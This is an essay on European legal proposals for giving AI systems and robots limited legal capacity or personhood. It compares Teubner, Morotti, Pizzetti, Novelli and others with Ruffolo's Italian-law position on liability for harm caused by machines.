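Several European lawyers would give machines only the legal capacity needed for the work they already do in business, such as choosing shares or concluding contracts. Because this is much less than full personhood, these lawyers don't have to decide how intelligent a machine must be. Others would use personhood as the law uses it for companies, to give victims one defendant with its own funds, and some reject personhood for machines altogether.

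### Limited legal capacity

The most detailed proposal comes from Gunther Teubner, the German theorist whose test of decision and communication Ruffolo borrowed. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, introduce the problem with a lawsuit over a trading computer called K1, which searched online sources to judge investors' mood and predict American stock futures. K1 looked promising in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. A Hong Kong businessman who lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018 sued the broker for $23 million. Beckers and Teubner argue that if everyone involved met their duties, current law leaves nobody liable, because a machine's failure does not in itself mean that anyone breached a duty.

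The client would have a better claim if a human employee had carelessly made the same trades, because the broker would be liable for the employee's mistake. Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, would close this gap by giving software such as K1 a limited legal capacity. A court could then treat the machine's own misbehaviour as a breach of duty, and the company using it would have to pay, so the machine would need no money of its own. The machine could also make contracts on the company's behalf, as a human agent does.

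Teubner reserves this status for software that makes decisions under uncertainty, pursues its own goals and behaves in ways nobody can predict, so a thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees would not qualify. He does not require the software to have a mind, and *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the longer article behind the proposal, describes software agents as "mathematically formalized information flows".

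The proposal still needs a standard of good behaviour, because legal capacity does not establish what a competent trading system would have done. A careful human broker also makes losing trades and owes nothing for them, so K1's client is worse off than a human broker's client only if a human who made the same trades would have been at fault.

Ruffolo rejects this solution for Italy because he thinks article 2049, on employers' liability, requires a human kind of wrong. He sees extending the article to machines mainly as a wish for future legislation and thinks judges could hardly do it by analogy. But near the end of his essay he reports that some Italian courts now apply article 2049 when the "employee" is a company. He even lists a claim under the article among those that might exist alongside a robot's own liability. He could still distinguish a company from a robot because a company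 has people behind it. But if the wrongdoer under article 2049 need not be a human being, his objection is weaker than it first appears.

Under Teubner's rule, a company could not escape liability by arguing that a robot's learned habit was a chance event, as a custodian might under article 2051. But the victim would have to show that the robot had misbehaved, which article 2051 does not require. German lawyers have more reason than Italian ones to want a new rule, because the German Civil Code has no general counterpart to article 2051.

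Beckers and Teubner use the employee model only where a court can single out one program. In their second example, a fictional variation on the Panama Papers investigation, journalists and software together sort a mass of documents and wrongly accuse a company of misconduct. If nobody can tell whether a person or the software made the mistake, Beckers and Teubner would treat the team as a single actor and apply enterprise liability. Their third example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when similarly programmed trading algorithms reinforced one another's actions and American share prices plunged. Each algorithm may have worked correctly on its own, so they propose an industry-wide fund. They set out the full scheme in their 2021 book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*.

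For the same reason, they oppose making every algorithm an electronic person. In a crash involving thousands of electronic persons, an investor would not know which one to sue. They think full personhood makes sense only for algorithms that act in their own interest.

Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposes a similar "halfway" status based on the German concept of partial legal capacity, which the law can grant for one purpose without granting it for all. Italian law has a comparable rule for an unborn child, who can inherit, though the right depends on its being born.

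Emanuela Morotti, in *Una soggettività a geometrie variabili per lo statuto giuridico dei robot*, separates being, having and acting to work out which parts of legal personhood a robot might receive. A robot has no character of its own and no place in a family or community, so she would not give it rights to a name, an image or privacy. Nor would she let it own assets, partly because nobody knows what would happen to its creditors if it became insolvent or to its contracts if it stopped working. But robots already act. When a trading system decides to buy 100 shares at a certain price, no human has made that decision, yet the contract is valid. Morotti would recognise the robot's capacity to act in such dealings, with the resulting property and obligations belonging to its user.

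Morotti anticipates the objection that nobody can be half a legal subject, and that a capacity to act makes no sense without a capacity to hold rights. She replies that lawyers built both concepts around human beings and have changed them before. The Roman slave, who could trade while remaining property, is a more direct answer. Her scheme is not meant to help accident victims and would not do so by itself. She treats liability as a separate question, and points out that an Italian association can be a legal subject even though its members may have to pay its debts.

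Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, suggests a status between thing and person that would let advanced robots hold limited rights and responsibilities. He calls it "legal agency" or "agentivity". He offers the idea as speculation and accepts that the law can continue to treat robots as products. His firmest condition is that robots must never have dignity, however capable they become, because courts would then have to weigh a robot's dignity against that of the people it endangered. He objects to full personhood partly because it is unclear who would fund the robot's obligations, but he doesn't say who would fund them under his own proposal either.

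One of his examples shows that a machine can have an official role without taking over anyone's responsibility. In September 2025 Albania named an AI system, Diella, as its minister for artificial intelligence. Under the presidential decree, Prime Minister Edi Rama kept full political and legal responsibility for setting it up and running it.

Moro (2026), in *Persona elettronica. Una finzione giuridica per l'intelligenza artificiale*, calls the electronic person a legal fiction, meaning something the law treats as true for a particular purpose. He criticises humanising machines because they imitate human behaviour, and thinks comparisons between AI and human consciousness rest on too narrow a view of the human subject. This argument undermines personhood based on resemblance to people but is compatible with a fiction adopted for practical reasons. Moro asks whether, and how far, advanced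 systems might qualify as electronic persons. In an earlier essay cited by Ruffolo, he ended by asking whether a new generation of rights and duties was emerging for human beings and "artificial subjectivities".

### The robot as a company

Claudio Novelli, writing as a doctoral researcher at Bologna, defends a "functionalist" justification for personhood, in which the law confers the status because it is useful, whatever the machine is like. He concentrates on liability. As Pizzetti describes the possible benefit, a directly accountable robot could shorten the chain of responsibility from manufacturer to programmer to seller.

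Suppose a surgical robot injures a patient, who cannot tell whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the firm that trained the software or the hospital was to blame. If the robot were a legal person with good insurance, she could claim against it alone and leave the four businesses to divide the cost. Morotti objects to comparing robots with companies because a company exists so that its members can act as one, whereas a robot does not represent a group. In this example, though, the robot's legal personhood would let the patient deal with the four businesses as one.

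In *Robot, Inc*, Wagner (2019) argues that AI unsettles the existing division of responsibility between those who make and supply products and those who own or use them. In another essay, quoted by Ruffolo, he says that the manufacturer, and no longer the driver, controls how an autonomous car behaves. If so, the manufacturer should bear much of the cost of compensation. A law that released it from liability in return for a small payment would benefit the business with the most control.

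The fund would also have to cover more than one claim. If a robot has €1 million and pays €900,000 to its first victim, the second can recover only €100,000. A minimum capital requirement would therefore have to oblige someone to refill the fund after each claim. Insurance could avoid this problem if the coverage limit applied to each accident and the policy did not lapse when the owner missed a payment.

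None of these conditions requires the robot to be a person. In 2013 the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "robotic peculium", which Pizzetti describes as an attempt to make robots directly accountable without full personhood. Another Italian, M. Rizzuti, has written about the comparison between the robot and the peculium.

Strict liability could also give the surgical patient a single defendant. Beckers and Teubner count Andrea Bertolini's 2020 study for the European Parliament among the works that treat algorithms as human tools and favour strict liability. They object that strict liability is unfair to an operator when programmers or producers created the risk. The law could meet much of that objection by letting the operator recover what it paid from those programmers or producers. Supporters of personhood would then need to show that it has some further advantage, such as lower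 costs or faster payment, that a fund or a strictly liable operator could not offer.

### Reasons for rejecting personhood

Personhood could make producers less careful, which is a strong practical reason to reject it. Pizzetti cites a May 2017 opinion in which the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, opposed any legal status for robots because of an "unacceptable risk of moral hazard".

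For example, a manufacturer could spend €50,000 to repair a fault that would otherwise cause €200,000 of harm. The repair saves the manufacturer money if it has to pay for the harm, but leaving the fault alone is cheaper if only the robot is liable and the manufacturer has put €30,000 into the robot's account. Insurance would restore the incentive to repair if the manufacturer paid the premiums and the insurer could detect the fault and charge for it, but detecting and pricing faults is difficult when a machine keeps learning after sale.

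In an early passage against electronic personality, Ruffolo quotes Giovanni Comandé's warning about a solution that "might create more problems than resolving one". The warning applies most strongly to full personhood, which raises questions about property, insolvency and punishment, and less to Teubner's employee model, under which the machine has no assets and the company pays.

The title of Silvia Salardi and Michele Saporiti's 2020 essay translates as "Why AI must not become a person". In the subtitle, they criticise the idea that machines will inevitably become more human.

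Fanetti asks whether traditional liability rules can work when identifying who controlled the risk is very costly or impossible, leaving aside what kind of being a machine is. He also cites a European Commission finding that liability was the main external obstacle for companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, with 43% naming it. This finding is evidence that businesses want clearer rules, but a clear rule making the operator liable could meet that need without personhood. The objections he reports about deterrence and the comparison with companies also count against personhood as a liability tool.

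### Where they differ from Ruffolo

The four writers in the table disagree with one another less about machines than about what legal status is for.

| Author | Is some harm left with nobody liable? | Whose money pays? | Does status require consciousness? | Is new legislation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffolo | Seldom, if courts use existing rules well | That of human beings and companies | Probably not | Mostly no |
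| Teubner | Yes, with single programs, mixed teams and networks | That of the company using the software, or a shared fund | No | Yes, at least for teams and networks |
| Morotti | Treats liability as a separate question | The user's, for the robot's contracts | Not for a capacity to act | A new concept of legal status comes first |
| Pizzetti | Leaves this open | Leaves this open | Not for "legal agency" | Only if lawmakers want the new status |

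Court judgments and insurance records could show whether autonomous systems cause harm for which nobody is liable. The relevant cases are those in which a victim proved that a system caused the harm but lost against every defendant, even though a similar mistake by a human employee would have led to compensation. Teubner's worry would apply in Italy too if custodians there often avoided liability by arguing that a machine's learned behaviour was a chance event, but if judges regularly rejected that defence, Ruffolo's rules would cover most physical injuries.

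Ruffolo's rules fit the flash crash less well, because they start from an identifiable thing, product or activity. An investor would struggle to use them if every algorithm had worked as intended. But investors also lose money when human traders panic, and usually nobody compensates them. The case for an industry fund would be stronger if research showed that algorithms make crashes more frequent or more severe.

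Neither Teubner's employee model nor Morotti's proposal gives the machine any assets, so the question of whether a machine's assets would add to human liability or replace it matters mainly for the company model. Before releasing producers and owners from liability, legislators could compare the proposed insurance limit with what courts award for the most serious injuries. They could also avoid the problem with a clause stating that the robot's liability does not change anyone else's.

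Views on whether electronic personhood requires consciousness depend on the purpose of the status. Pizzetti cites a UNESCO ethics commission, which said in 2017 that algorithms should not be called persons unless they had qualities such as free will, self-consciousness and moral agency. But a judge could not use a test for consciousness to decide whether the trading system K1 had traded badly or whether its contracts bound the broker.

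Such a test might matter for protection, but no experiment can settle the disagreement between Pizzetti and Ruffolo, because they disagree about which qualities deserve moral and legal recognition. Pizzetti ties dignity to human life and would deny it even to a conscious machine, whereas Ruffolo thinks intelligence may be enough for protection.

Ruffolo generally opposes new legislation, but he wants compulsory insurance or a fund for self-driving cars, technical rules for each sector, and a register of autonomous systems. Judges could extend article 2049 to machines by analogy, but they could not create a compulsory levy, because article 23 of the Italian Constitution requires a basis in statute for any imposed payment.

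Beckers and Teubner also warn against separate rules for each technology, asking why car accidents should attract strict liability while hospital patients go unprotected from algorithmic errors. That criticism applies to Ruffolo's approach, since a pedestrian can rely on article 2054 but a patient injured by a surgical robot cannot. The Italian parliament could reduce the difference by amending article 2051 so that a custodian could no longer plead a machine's learned behaviour as a chance event. This would give the patient much of the protection Teubner wants without changing the robot's legal status as a thing.
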